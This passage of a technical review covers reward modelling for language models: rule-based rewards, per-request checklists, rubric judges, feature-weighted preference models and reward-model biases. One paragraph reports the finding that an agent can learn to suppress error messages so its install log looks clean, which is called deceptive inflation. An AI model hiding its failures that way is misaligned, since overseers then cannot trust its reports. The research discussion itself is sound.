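There is clearer evidence that a developer can steer the policy by changing the rule. Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the share of sentences that the factuality model accepted from 76% to 86%, and made answers almost 50% longer. This took a new training run but no new labels. The team also removed each reward model in turn, and the resulting faults were different enough that a developer who saw either one would know which model to check. Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches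 of the source passages, and without the factuality model it answered directly but made things up.

### Propositions with fitted weights

OpenAI's rule-based rewards began with a problem in how some of its annotators ranked replies to users who had mentioned self-harm. They favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to people in other countries. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) note in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that fixing such a problem often means relabelling the data or collecting more.

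They started from a written policy that sorts requests by the reply they call for: a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal, or compliance. They then broke the policy down into yes/no propositions about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" and "is judgmental towards the user". For each proposition, a judge model estimates the probability that it is true. The policy ranks combinations of propositions. When a request calls for a refusal, for example, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above a reply containing the forbidden material. The total reward is

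$$R(x,y) = r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here r_help is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on preferences about helpfulness, and φ_i is either the probability of one proposition or the probability that the reply belongs to a class such as "ideal" or "unacceptable". To find the weights w_i, the team generated replies of known quality and minimised

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R(x,y_{\text{worse}}) - R(x,y_{\text{better}})\bigr)$$

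over pairs of them. This loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. The weights therefore enforce a ranking that somebody wrote down, and no annotator's preferences about safety enter them. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough. The only human labels were for 518 replies, which the researchers used to tune the judge model's instructions.

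Researchers who knew the policy well then rated the trained models without knowing which was which:

| Training data | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Plus human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it gives safety and usefulness equal weight, and the win for rule-based rewards depends on that weighting. The model trained on human ratings produced no disallowed content in this test. If dangerous and safe requests were equally common, a developer who thought an unsafe reply was more than about four and a half times as bad as a needless refusal would prefer that model.

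The human ratings also contained too few examples of annotators marking down a needless refusal, a flaw that careful collection might have avoided. In a first attempt, the model trained on them refused every safe request in the evaluation, and Mu and colleagues had to repair the data before making the comparison. They see this as a general risk, since ratings can fail to capture part of the instructions given to annotators. A stated rule applies to every reply, whether or not the annotators saw one like it.

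### Checklists written for each request

A fixed set of propositions suits a safety policy, but a request for a sonnet or a tax summary needs its own list. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had a large language model write a list for each of 130,000 real user requests. They gave the model answers of varying quality, and it listed the ways they could fail and rated each item's importance from 0 to 100.

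A judge model scored each answer on each item 25 times, and the team averaged the scores. If a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a word appears, its result counted for half of that item's score. The team then took a weighted average of the item scores to get each answer's overall score. The policy still learned from verdicts about which of two answers was better, but a rule computed those verdicts by comparing the overall scores.

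The team compared this with Skywork, a leading reward model trained on preferences, and with the same judge model giving one overall score without a checklist. Higher is better throughout:

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | Judge without checklist | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict, whole prompt) | 72.5 | 68.0 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
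| FollowBench (every constraint met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

The last two columns are the cleanest comparison because they use the same judge, and the checklist scores higher in every row. The paper's title overstates the checklist's advantage over the reward model, since each kind of label did best on tests that resemble it. Checklists won the three benchmarks that test explicit constraints, while Skywork won the two that compare whole answers to everyday requests, AlpacaEval by a wide margin. On IFEval, the checklist's gain over the untrained model was only a tenth of a point under strict marking and about two points under looser marking.

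Skywork was also better at predicting which of two answers people prefer, particularly on safety, where it was right 93.0% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the checklist score. Even so, training with Skywork evidently didn't teach models to follow explicit constraints any better than training with the checklist score did.

### Judges that check before they score

Shan and Shao list more than a dozen rubric-based methods from 2026. Two developments are directly relevant to the case for asking for observations: judges that collect evidence before they score, and rubrics for systems that take actions as well as write text.

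Language models are bad at counting letters, and a model that judges an answer only by reading it has the same weakness. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, give the example of a user who wants the letter p to appear at least 15 times. One answer has 16 and the other has 13. A judge that only read the answers chose the wrong one every time, whichever came first. Liu and Wang's own judge, part of a system called ReVeR, wrote a one-line program to count the letters and chose correctly in all six runs.

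ReVeR divides its criteria into hard rules, which an answer meets or doesn't, and principles such as vividness, which it scores from 0 to 100. If an answer meets h hard rules and its average score on the principles is m, the total is

$$S = h + \frac{m}{101}$$

The second term is always below 1, so vividness can't make up for breaking one more hard rule. In the example, the answers scored 3.10 and 2.00.

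On eleven sets of preference pairs, ReVeR picked the human-preferred answer 69.1% of the time on average. The best earlier rubric-based model scored 66.3%. The best model that reasons to an overall verdict scored 65.8%, although it has eight times as many parameters as ReVeR's base model. ReVeR's lead came mostly from requests with explicit instructions. In ordinary chat, the large verdict models reached 95.3%, while ReVeR scored 85.4%. ReVeR also needed its special training, since its base model scored only 57.0% when it ran programs under the same procedure without that training.

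Liu and Wang write criteria from the request alone, arguing that a list drawn from sample answers will overlook requirements that every sample met or every sample missed. Viswanathan and colleagues found that lists written from the request alone were less effective for training. Models trained with them scored 72.8 on FollowBench, against 75.3 for models trained with lists drawn from sample answers. The two results come from different systems, so neither settles the question.

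Liu and Wang also tried rewarding the model that writes the criteria whenever its list favoured the answer people preferred. Accuracy on the preference pairs rose by one point, but the lists became less similar to those written by experts. For requests with explicit instructions, their F1 match with the expert lists fell from 46.3 to 38.1. General qualities such as accuracy replaced plain requirements such as "write entirely in Spanish". Tuning a rubric to reproduce verdicts may therefore remove some of the items that made it easy to check.

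*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to train agents, AI systems that act through tools such as web search and file management. The rubric covers which tools the agent called, what inputs it gave them, whether its final response was safe, and whether it was helpful. Each of these dimensions has yes/no criteria, such as whether the agent called a required tool. A program checks all the criteria except whether the agent refused, which a judge model decides.

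They compared this with two simpler rewards. One was a single safe-or-unsafe verdict from a guard model, and the other a crude rule based on whether the agent refused, whether it used any tool, and whether the tools were safe. The figures are average risk across four safety benchmarks, where lower is better:

| Model | Before training | Guard model's verdict | Crude rule | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
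| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% | 26.0% | 24.2% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8% | 27.7% | 26.4% | 24.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1% | training failed | training failed | 28.2% |

The crude rule is also based on observations, but it did little better than the verdict. Most of the advantage on the smallest model came from the detail of the full rubric. GPT-5.1 wrote that rubric for each scenario and could specify which tools and inputs were dangerous there, so it also contained information the guard model lacked. A guard model given the same information might have narrowed the gap.

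Because the rubric has separate criteria, Loye and colleagues could remove some of them and measure the effect, which a single verdict would not allow. Removing the criteria for the final response lowered Qwen3-8B's safety score by 12 points. Removing the criteria for tool inputs raised the safety score by 6.2 points but lowered the score for ordinary tool use by 3.8.

### What a false belief does to a verdict

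Being able to check labels matters most when annotators value the right things but have the facts wrong. Suppose an annotator shares the clinic's priorities exactly but believes that answer B gives the right dose limit and answer A the wrong one. By the clinic's weights, B would then score 0.74 and A 0.26, so the annotator chooses B. If another annotator knows that B's limit is unsafe but chooses it for its warm tone, the record is the same.

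More formally, an annotator who weighs features as the rubric does will prefer A to B when

$$\sum_k w_k\, b_k(A) > \sum_k w_k\, b_k(B)$$

where w_k is how much they care about feature k and b_k is how strongly they believe that the answer has it. The comparison reveals only which sum is larger, and many combinations of values and beliefs would produce the same result. Collecting more comparisons helps if the mistakes are random. It does not help if most people share the same misconception, because the reward model then learns the misconception as though it were a preference. On the observation form, the mistake is one wrong tick beside the dose limit. Correcting it restores A's lead of 0.63 to 0.37 without anyone having to question the annotator's values.

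Annotators' preferences can also depend on their beliefs about the system in training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If annotators prefer that road because they overestimate how well the car drives, a car trained on their preferences may take it, drive imperfectly and go over the edge.

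To see whether such beliefs matter in practice, they showed people pairs of legal simulated drives, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. After attention checks, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. All three groups would presumably have given much the same answers to questions such as which car was faster, or how much room each car left a pedestrian.

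Dandekar and colleagues also work out how much damage a false belief can do. In a simplified setting where the policy follows every preference exactly, misjudging the value of one action by δ can lower the policy's total reward by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ, between 0 and 1, is how much each later step counts relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, the loss could be ten times the original mistake. In their simulations on a small grid with a cliff, accurate beliefs usually gave the best results, but not always. When the agent made a random move 10% of the time, preferences that assumed a perfect agent worked better than preferences that assumed the true error rate.

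This supports asking for observations less strongly than it first appears to. Preferring the inland road was reasonable if the car really was unreliable, and somebody still has to judge how reliable it will be. Under a stated rule, engineers who have tested the car can make that judgment when they set the weight on keeping away from the cliff. Dandekar and colleagues recommend the simpler remedy of continuing to collect preferences while telling annotators about the agent's known limitations. They also cite earlier attempts to infer people's mistaken beliefs along with their goals, but those methods need a good model of how people make mistakes.

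Annotators may also see only part of what happened. Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, discuss an agent that installs software while a human evaluator sees only the log. Suppressing error messages makes the log cleaner, so comparisons can reward the agent for hiding its failures, a fault the paper calls deceptive inflation. The opposite fault, overjustification, is spending effort on reassuring the evaluator at the expense of the task.

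### When the observation is wrong

Lang's example is a problem for observations too. Someone who reads the cleaned-up log will tick "installed without errors" as readily as they would prefer that agent overall, and the patient's annotator will tick "states the dose limit correctly" for answer B. Asking for observations makes such false beliefs easier to find if someone with better information looks for them, but it does not remove them.

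Machines also make observation errors. Mu and colleagues tested judge models of four sizes on their yes/no propositions, and average accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest, worse than a coin toss, to 94% for the largest. Models trained with the weaker judges refused more safe requests. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the factuality model agreed with human labels on 78% of sentences and often went wrong when an answer paraphrased its source. Programs make mistakes too. In one of Viswanathan and colleagues' examples, a program confirmed that a garbled string of several languages was Spanish, while the judge model gave the string a score of zero.

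Errors also add up on long forms, as they can when a judge model checks 57 rules one by one. If each tick has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 46% of forms with twelve criteria will contain at least one error. Many of these errors will be too small to change which answer wins, and independent errors partly cancel out, but an error on a heavily weighted criterion may still change the winner.

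Verdicts share most of these weaknesses, since an annotator who misreads an answer will misjudge it too. In one direct comparison, by Wu and colleagues, the completeness model picked the answer with less missing information 71% of the time, while the model trained on overall preferences matched the human choice only 57% of the time.

A developer can also reword a question so that the annotator needs less expertise. An annotator needs medical knowledge to answer "Is the stated limit correct?" but can answer "What limit does the answer state?" just by reading, and a program can then compare the number with the leaflet. If the recommended limit later changes, the clinic can update one figure and rescore its old answers without anyone rereading them.

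## The case for collecting both

A clinic that asks its annotators only what dose limit an answer states still has to decide how much a correct limit should count. In the painkiller example, the weights came from a general scheme for essential, important and optional criteria. Nobody asked doctors or patients whether a correct limit matters about three times as much as politeness. Advocates of collecting both kinds of label would use observations to describe the answers and verdicts to show how much each feature should count.

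The simplest way to do this is to put a weighted sum of features into the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_k w_k\,[f_k(A) - f_k(B)]\Bigr)$$

Here f_k(A) is 1 if answer A has feature k and 0 if not, and training fits the weights w_k to make people's recorded choices most probable. The two painkiller answers differ on all four lines of the form, so a preference for A shows only that the dose limit and the liver risk together outweigh politeness and the advice to see a doctor. A second pair that differed only in politeness would isolate the weight of politeness. With enough varied pairs, a developer could estimate all four weights without asking anyone to put a number on them.

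### Asking for the choice and the reason

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask more of annotators than the other designs do. In their main task, people choose between mushrooms that vary in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. An annotator picks the better mushroom, then the one with the better colour, the better smell and so on, and finally describes which features mattered. The training loss combines the choices between mushrooms with the choices between features:

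$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{pairs}} + \beta\,L_{\text{features}}$$

L_pairs is the usual Bradley–Terry loss for whole mushrooms, L_features applies the same loss to one feature at a time, and β sets the balance between them. Setting β to 0.5 worked best. The answers to the feature questions are also judgments, just smaller ones, because the program already has data on what each mushroom looks like and only has to learn what people value.

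The program can also use the written description to create more training data. If an annotator doesn't mention a feature, the program treats it as irrelevant to the choice, swaps its values between the two mushrooms, and adds the new pair with the same winner. Suppose mushroom 1 has features (0, 1) and mushroom 2 has (10, 2), where the first number is the amount of poison. If the annotator prefers mushroom 1 and mentions only the poison, the program adds the pair (0, 2) and (10, 1), with (0, 2) as the winner.

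A model trained only on the original pair could wrongly attribute the annotator's choice to the second feature. With a weight of −3 on that feature and none on poison, it would give the observed choice a probability of 95%. But it would give the choice in the swapped pair a probability of only 5%, so training on both pairs moves the weight onto poison. If an annotator mentions one feature out of six, a single answer can produce up to 31 extra pairs.

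In simulations with perfectly accurate annotators, the full method needed fewer comparisons to identify the best mushroom than training on choices alone. Its advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. Peng and colleagues also tried the method on flight bookings, using descriptions that people had written for an earlier study. Flights had eight features, including price, airline and number of stops, and GPT-4 turned each description into a list of the features that mattered. The full method again needed fewer comparisons on average across 20 sets of preferences.

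To find out how much work this is for annotators, Peng and colleagues gave a different form to each of three groups of twelve people. The first group only made choices, the second also answered the feature questions, and the third did both and wrote descriptions. The third group did not take significantly longer than the first or report significantly more frustration, but the second group did take longer and found the task harder. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing what matters comes more naturally to people. But the third form included every question on the second, so it can hardly have been less work. With groups this small, chance seems a likelier explanation.

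The method is also harder to apply to text. A program can swap the weights of two mushrooms, but to swap the politeness of answers A and B, someone would have to rewrite both answers without changing anything else. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

### Fitting weights to people's choices

Most other designs ask annotators only to choose between two answers and get the observations from a language model. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model rate answers from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as whether an answer was factually correct, gave enough detail or was too long. They added the answer's length as a fourteenth feature, then fitted one weight per feature to people's choices, using the formula above with ratings in place of yes/no labels.

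The resulting model picked the best of 16 answers, and Claude 2 compared that pick with a random answer from the same 16. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the pick won 74.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for a standard reward model trained on the same choices and built on the same language model. Using GPT-3.5 to produce the ratings fed to the model raised its win rate to 81.0%. On a second dataset, of forum replies, the version without GPT-3.5 won 58.0% of the time and the standard reward model 56.4%, a difference well within the margin of error.

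One of the 13 features, however, was a language model's rating of whether the answer was "helpful", which is close to an overall verdict. That rating alone won 70.7% of the time on the first dataset, so it accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement over the standard model. The other features and the fitted weights added 3.5 percentage points, about one standard error. The design does need little data, since weights fitted to separate samples gave consistent scores once each sample had more than about 500 comparisons.

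These weights are the same for every prompt, which invites the particularists' objection that a feature's importance depends on context. ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, partly answers it. The team first trained the model to predict ratings of 19 qualities, using eight datasets. They then used ten datasets of paired answers, with the preferred answer marked in each pair, to train a small "gating" network, which sets the weights for each prompt:

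$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, r'_k(x,y)$$

Here r′_k is the predicted rating for quality k, after a correction for length, and g_k(x) is its weight for prompt x. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Because they depend on the prompt, safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for an algebra question. The network could also learn to use different weights when a patient has already taken an overdose, because that fact is in the prompt. But it cannot lower the weight on humor when the answer is offensive, because its only input is the prompt.

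ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. The standard reward model it was built on scored 83.6, and a reward model with more than 40 times as many parameters as ArmoRM scored 89.3. Some of the gain over the standard model may come from the additional labels rather than the design.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by collecting both kinds of label for the same answers. Annotators rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better of two answers, said how much better it was, and wrote a justification. The team removed pairs on which annotators disagreed too much, which left 7,118 pairs.

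| Labels used for training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| All five ratings | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring how strong they were | 91.5 |
| Choices, with strong ones counting for more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted choices | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

Extrapolation means moving the model's parameters further in the direction that the second stage of training moved them. Without it, combining the two formats beat the better single format by 0.7 points. The two formats did contain somewhat different information. In 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one.

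This supports collecting two kinds of label, but provides little evidence about observations. Helpfulness is an overall judgment of one answer, so the best model combined two kinds of judgment. Adding the four narrower ratings to helpfulness lowered the score slightly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest this may be because the five aims can conflict.

### Working back from verdicts to criteria

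In the designs above, someone has to choose the features in advance. Annotators could write the criteria themselves, as members of the public did for the CoVal dataset. Several teams have instead tried to infer criteria from people's existing verdicts.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model gives feedback according to a written list of principles. In the reversed method, a language model proposes principles that might explain each human choice between two answers, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each principle to every pair of answers, and the method keeps the principles that match the human choices more often than they contradict them.

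To test a recovered list, they gave it to a language model and measured how well the model reproduced choices it had not seen. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, GPT-4o did about as well with a list drawn from 65 pairs as with none, as expected, because it already shares most of these preferences. The team therefore reversed all the labels. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices without a list, but with 66% when given a list recovered from other reversed pairs. The list conveyed some information about the labels, but it was a crude summary, since taking the opposite of GPT-4o's usual choice would have matched about 73%.

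Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, check each criterion earlier. Their method, which later work calls Auto-Rubric, writes criteria for one pair at a time, tests whether a judge model using them picks the answer people preferred, and revises them if it doesn't. It then selects a varied set by maximising

$$C(E) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Bigl(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m}E^{\top}E\Bigr)$$

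where each column of E is a numerical representation of one criterion's meaning, m is the number of criteria selected, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance. The determinant is large when the criteria point in different directions and small when they repeat each other. The process stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria.

Using these criteria, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% on RewardBench2, a harder successor to RewardBench. A conventional reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.20%. But Qwen3-8B already scored 74.37% without any criteria, and 78.93% with a general judging prompt that people had written for another benchmark. It had evidently learned a good deal about human preferences in its earlier training, and the criteria helped it apply that knowledge, so the result does not mean that 70 comparisons can replace 26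 million. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the method to generated and edited images, where it raised three judge models' agreement with human preferences by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points.

Criteria can also make a judge worse. For *C2* (2026), Kawabata and Sugawara trained two small models to judge pairs of answers, and then had each base model write a rubric for every pair. Using these rubrics lowered one judge's average accuracy from 55.0% to 52.8% and raised the other's only from 74.7% to 75.6%. They then had GPT-5 sort rubrics by quality and tested the judges on 300 difficult pairs:

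| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

These differences probably exaggerate the effect of careful writing, because GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. A rubric that favored the wrong answer was therefore likely to get a poor grade. Even so, a judge can do worse with a bad rubric than with none.

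C2 is meant to prevent this using only ordinary verdicts. For each pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics, and the method measures how each one changes the model's confidence in the answer people preferred. It then trains one model to write helpful rubrics and another to recognise and ignore misleading ones. Average accuracy rose to 58.3% for the weaker judge and 78.5% for the stronger one. But rubrics from a model four times as large raised the weaker judge's accuracy to 70.4% without any of this training. Selecting rubrics by whether they lead to the verdict is also risky. When Liu and Wang rewarded rubrics in a similar way, the rubrics became less like those that experts wrote.

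The designs differ greatly in what they require of people:

| Design | What annotators provide | Where the features come from |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | A choice, a preference for each feature, and a description of what mattered | A fixed list |
| Go and colleagues | A choice | A fixed list, rated by a language model |
| ArmoRM | A choice, plus ratings from existing datasets | The qualities rated in those datasets |
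| HelpSteer2-Preference | Five ratings per answer, a choice with its strength, and a justification | A fixed list |
| Inverse Constitutional AI, Auto-Rubric and C2 | A choice | A language model writes them |

### When the stated reason is not the real one

Designs that ask people why they chose an answer rely on people knowing their own reasons. Psychologists have often found that people explain their choices with reasons that did not cause them. The mushroom study could not test for this because Peng and colleagues gave participants the right reasons, telling them which features to value and training them to calculate each mushroom's score.

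The people who gave the judgments in HelpSteer2-Preference also wrote justifications for them, but training on these justifications did not help. A model that learned to write a justification before choosing scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while one that learned only to name the better answer scored 90.0. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that a model can learn why one answer is better more effectively on its own than from people's explanations. The lower score may also reflect that writing a convincing paragraph is harder than naming the better answer, and that the justifications were few and had no fixed format. The result is stronger evidence about how useful such text is for training than about whether it is sincere.

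A false reason is especially harmful when the training method also assumes that anything the annotator left out was unimportant. Suppose an annotator picks the longer of two answers because it looks thorough, but writes that it was more accurate. Peng and colleagues' method would swap the lengths and teach the model that length made no difference. This removes a bias if the annotator was only impressed by length. But if the extra length contained explanations that patients need, it removes something they value, and neither the choice nor the stated reason shows which happened.

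Recovering reasons from choices avoids asking people to explain themselves, and it can reveal habits few would admit to. Some of the lists of principles Findeis and colleagues recovered from AlpacaEval included a preference for wordy or redundant answers. They doubt that annotators followed such a rule consciously. They also point out that their method finds principles that match the choices, not the ones people used, and that several quite different lists may match equally well.

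### Biases that the weights inherit

Fitted weights reproduce whatever influenced the verdicts, including things that should not have. With the same method, Findeis and colleagues found that "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted about 57% of the choices it applied to in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. A preference for numbered lists predicted 73% of the relevant choices in AlpacaEval. Preferences can also be opposite in different datasets. People in PRISM, an international survey of chatbot users, chose the answer that put neutrality before information 58% of the time, compared with 41% in Chatbot Arena. Whether fitted weights rewarded or penalised neutrality would therefore depend on which of the two datasets a developer used.

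A reward model trained only on verdicts can have the same biases without listing them anywhere. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, looked for them in an open-source reward model trained partly on 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer for 19 features. Two were the intended ones, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were what they call "spoilers". They then fitted

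$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_k \beta_k f_k(t) + \text{error}$$

where r(t) is the reward for text t, α_i allows for differences between prompts, and β_k is how much the reward rises when feature k is present and the other listed features stay the same. Harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence 0.81, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2.

The result looks less bad when compared with the model before it trained on these comparisons. After training only on other data, the model added 1.40 points for eloquence and subtracted 0.85 for harmlessness, so training on the verdicts moved both weights in the intended direction. The remaining reward for eloquence may be a bias, or people may reasonably think that well-written answers are better.

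The trained model still ranked 26% of the pairs opposite to the human label, and it had matched the human label on about a third of those before training. GPT-4 Turbo often agreed with the model on these pairs, so some of the human labels may be careless or close to arbitrary. The model's fault was clearer in a second test, where its agreement with the human labels fell by three points after Revel and colleagues had a language model change the tone of a small sample of answers. Among pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same, making the preferred answer less positive raised the odds of a new error by 13%.

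Separate features at least give a developer something to correct. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's 19 ratings rose with verbosity, so they adjusted each one:

$$r'_k = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

They chose λ_k so that the adjusted rating did not correlate with verbosity across a reference dataset. This removes the reward for padding, but it can also penalise an answer that is longer because it is more complete. The clinic could make a similar correction by hand if annotators' fondness for warm replies gave politeness too much weight. But the clinic would then be setting that weight itself instead of deriving it from the annotators' verdicts.

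### Features that arrive together

Even unbiased verdicts may not show which feature deserves the credit. Suppose that, in every pair the clinic collects, the answer with the correct dose limit is also the more polite one, and that the two answers are otherwise alike. If people choose it three times in four, the two weights must add up to about 1.1, but the data do not show how to divide them:

| Weight for dose limit | Weight for politeness | Predicted share choosing the correct, polite answer | Correct but curt against polite but wrong |
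|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 75% | Correct answer wins |
| 0 | 1.1 | 75% | Polite answer wins |
| 2.1 | −1.0 | 75% | Correct answer wins |

More pairs of the same kind would not help, because all three sets of weights predict them equally well. In practice, features are rarely this strongly correlated, but even a weaker correlation makes the weights unstable.

The compositional preference models seem to have this problem. Go and colleagues found that most of their features were positively correlated, and the fitted weights depended on which language model did the rating. All the weights below come from the same human choices about helpfulness:

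| Feature | Rated by GPT-3.5 | Rated by Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Takes the user's context into account | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Relevant | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Easy to read | 0.184 | −0.120 |

If the weights showed what people value, the first column would mean that people like readable answers and the second that they dislike them. Some of the difference must come from how the two models rate answers, since Flan-T5 is much weaker. But Claude 2 usually preferred the answers chosen with either set of weights to a random one, so a model can predict choices fairly well without reliably showing the reasons for them.

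Statistical methods only partly solve the problem of correlated features. Revel and colleagues removed a feature from their regression when the other features explained more than 80% of its variation. This makes the remaining weights more stable, but they may absorb the removed feature's effect. Go and colleagues used regularisation, a penalty on large weights. One common form, which penalises the squares of the weights, would split the total weight evenly between the clinic's two features, without any evidence that they matter equally.

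Better data would help more. Peng and colleagues' swaps separate features that usually occur together, but they rely on what annotators say about their reasons. The clinic could instead collect choices between answers like A and B, where one is more accurate and the other is warmer. If good answers tend to be good in several ways at once, such pairs will be rare among ordinary chatbot replies, and someone will have to write them.

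## Can a verdict be rebuilt from separately recorded observations?

Even if the clinic writes those pairs, collects people's choices and fits weights that match what its doctors and patients care about, its scores could still disagree with the verdicts the same people would give if they judged each answer directly. A ticked box doesn't record how sure the annotator was. Small mistakes can add up to large ones, and a vote on the parts can contradict a vote on the whole. In a weighted sum, several minor merits can also outweigh a dangerous fault.

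### Sixty per cent sure

Imagine a forum moderator who thinks a post probably contains a threat. If the question is whether it contains one, and neither mistake is worse than the other, the sensible answer is yes whenever yes is more likely than no. If the question is whether to remove the post, the costs of the two mistakes matter. Let p be the probability that the post contains a threat, C_wrong the cost of removing a harmless post, and C_missed the cost of leaving a threat up. Removal has the lower expected cost when

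$$p\,C_{\text{missed}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{C_{\text{wrong}}}{C_{\text{wrong}}+C_{\text{missed}}}$$

If a wrongful removal is three times as bad as a missed threat, a moderator should remove a post only when more than 75% sure that it contains a threat. A moderator who is 60% sure should therefore tick "contains a threat" but leave the post up. A rule that removes every post with that tick would remove this one, even though the moderator answered both questions correctly. This may be the benefit of the doubt that Balagopalan and colleagues suspected their annotators of giving.

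The error can also go the other way. Suppose a post has an independent 40% chance of containing each of three forbidden features. A careful annotator would tick none. Yet the chance that the post contains at least one is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, which justifies removal even at the 75% threshold. Telling annotators to tick a box only when they are 75% sure would therefore not solve the problem.

If moderators record a probability for each feature, such as 60%, instead of ticking a box, the forum can combine the probabilities and set a threshold for removal based on how bad each kind of mistake is. It can change the threshold later without new labels. The probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the features people call 60% likely are present. If people say 80% when they are right only 60% of the time, the forum will remove posts it should have left up. It can correct for this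 by checking a sample of labels against the facts. That is harder for a feature such as "obscene", because 60% could mean that the moderator is unsure or that the post is a borderline case, and there may be no fact to check.

### Small errors under different rules

If annotators wrongly report each of three features 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, a rule that any one feature is a violation will flag

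$$1-(1-0.05)^3 \approx 14\%$$

of harmless posts. If one post in ten really breaks the rule, and annotators catch all of those, the forum will flag about 23 posts in every hundred, and 13 of them will be harmless. A rule that requires all three features has the opposite weakness. It will almost never flag a post that has none of them, but if annotators miss each feature 5% of the time, it will miss 14% of real violations.

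False positives that add up in this way cannot fully explain the labelling gap that Balagopalan and colleagues found. The accumulation changes only the combined result, but the descriptive annotators also reported 11 of the 12 single features more often, so the answers already differed before any rule combined them.

Extra labels can correct many labelling errors. If three people check each feature and the majority decides, a 5% error rate falls to 0.7%, and the share of harmless posts flagged falls from 14% to about 2%. This triples the labelling work and does not correct mistakes that most people share.

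### Voting on the parts or on the whole

Suppose a forum bans posts that name a private person and reveal where that person lives. Three moderators read the same post:

| | Names a private person | Reveals where they live | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Moderator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Moderator 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every moderator applies the rule correctly to what they saw. For each condition, a majority thinks that it holds, but a majority also thinks that the post doesn't break the rule. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The usual example is a court that has to decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces the dilemma to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 work on court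 decisions, and credits List and Pettit with the first mathematical treatment, in 2002.

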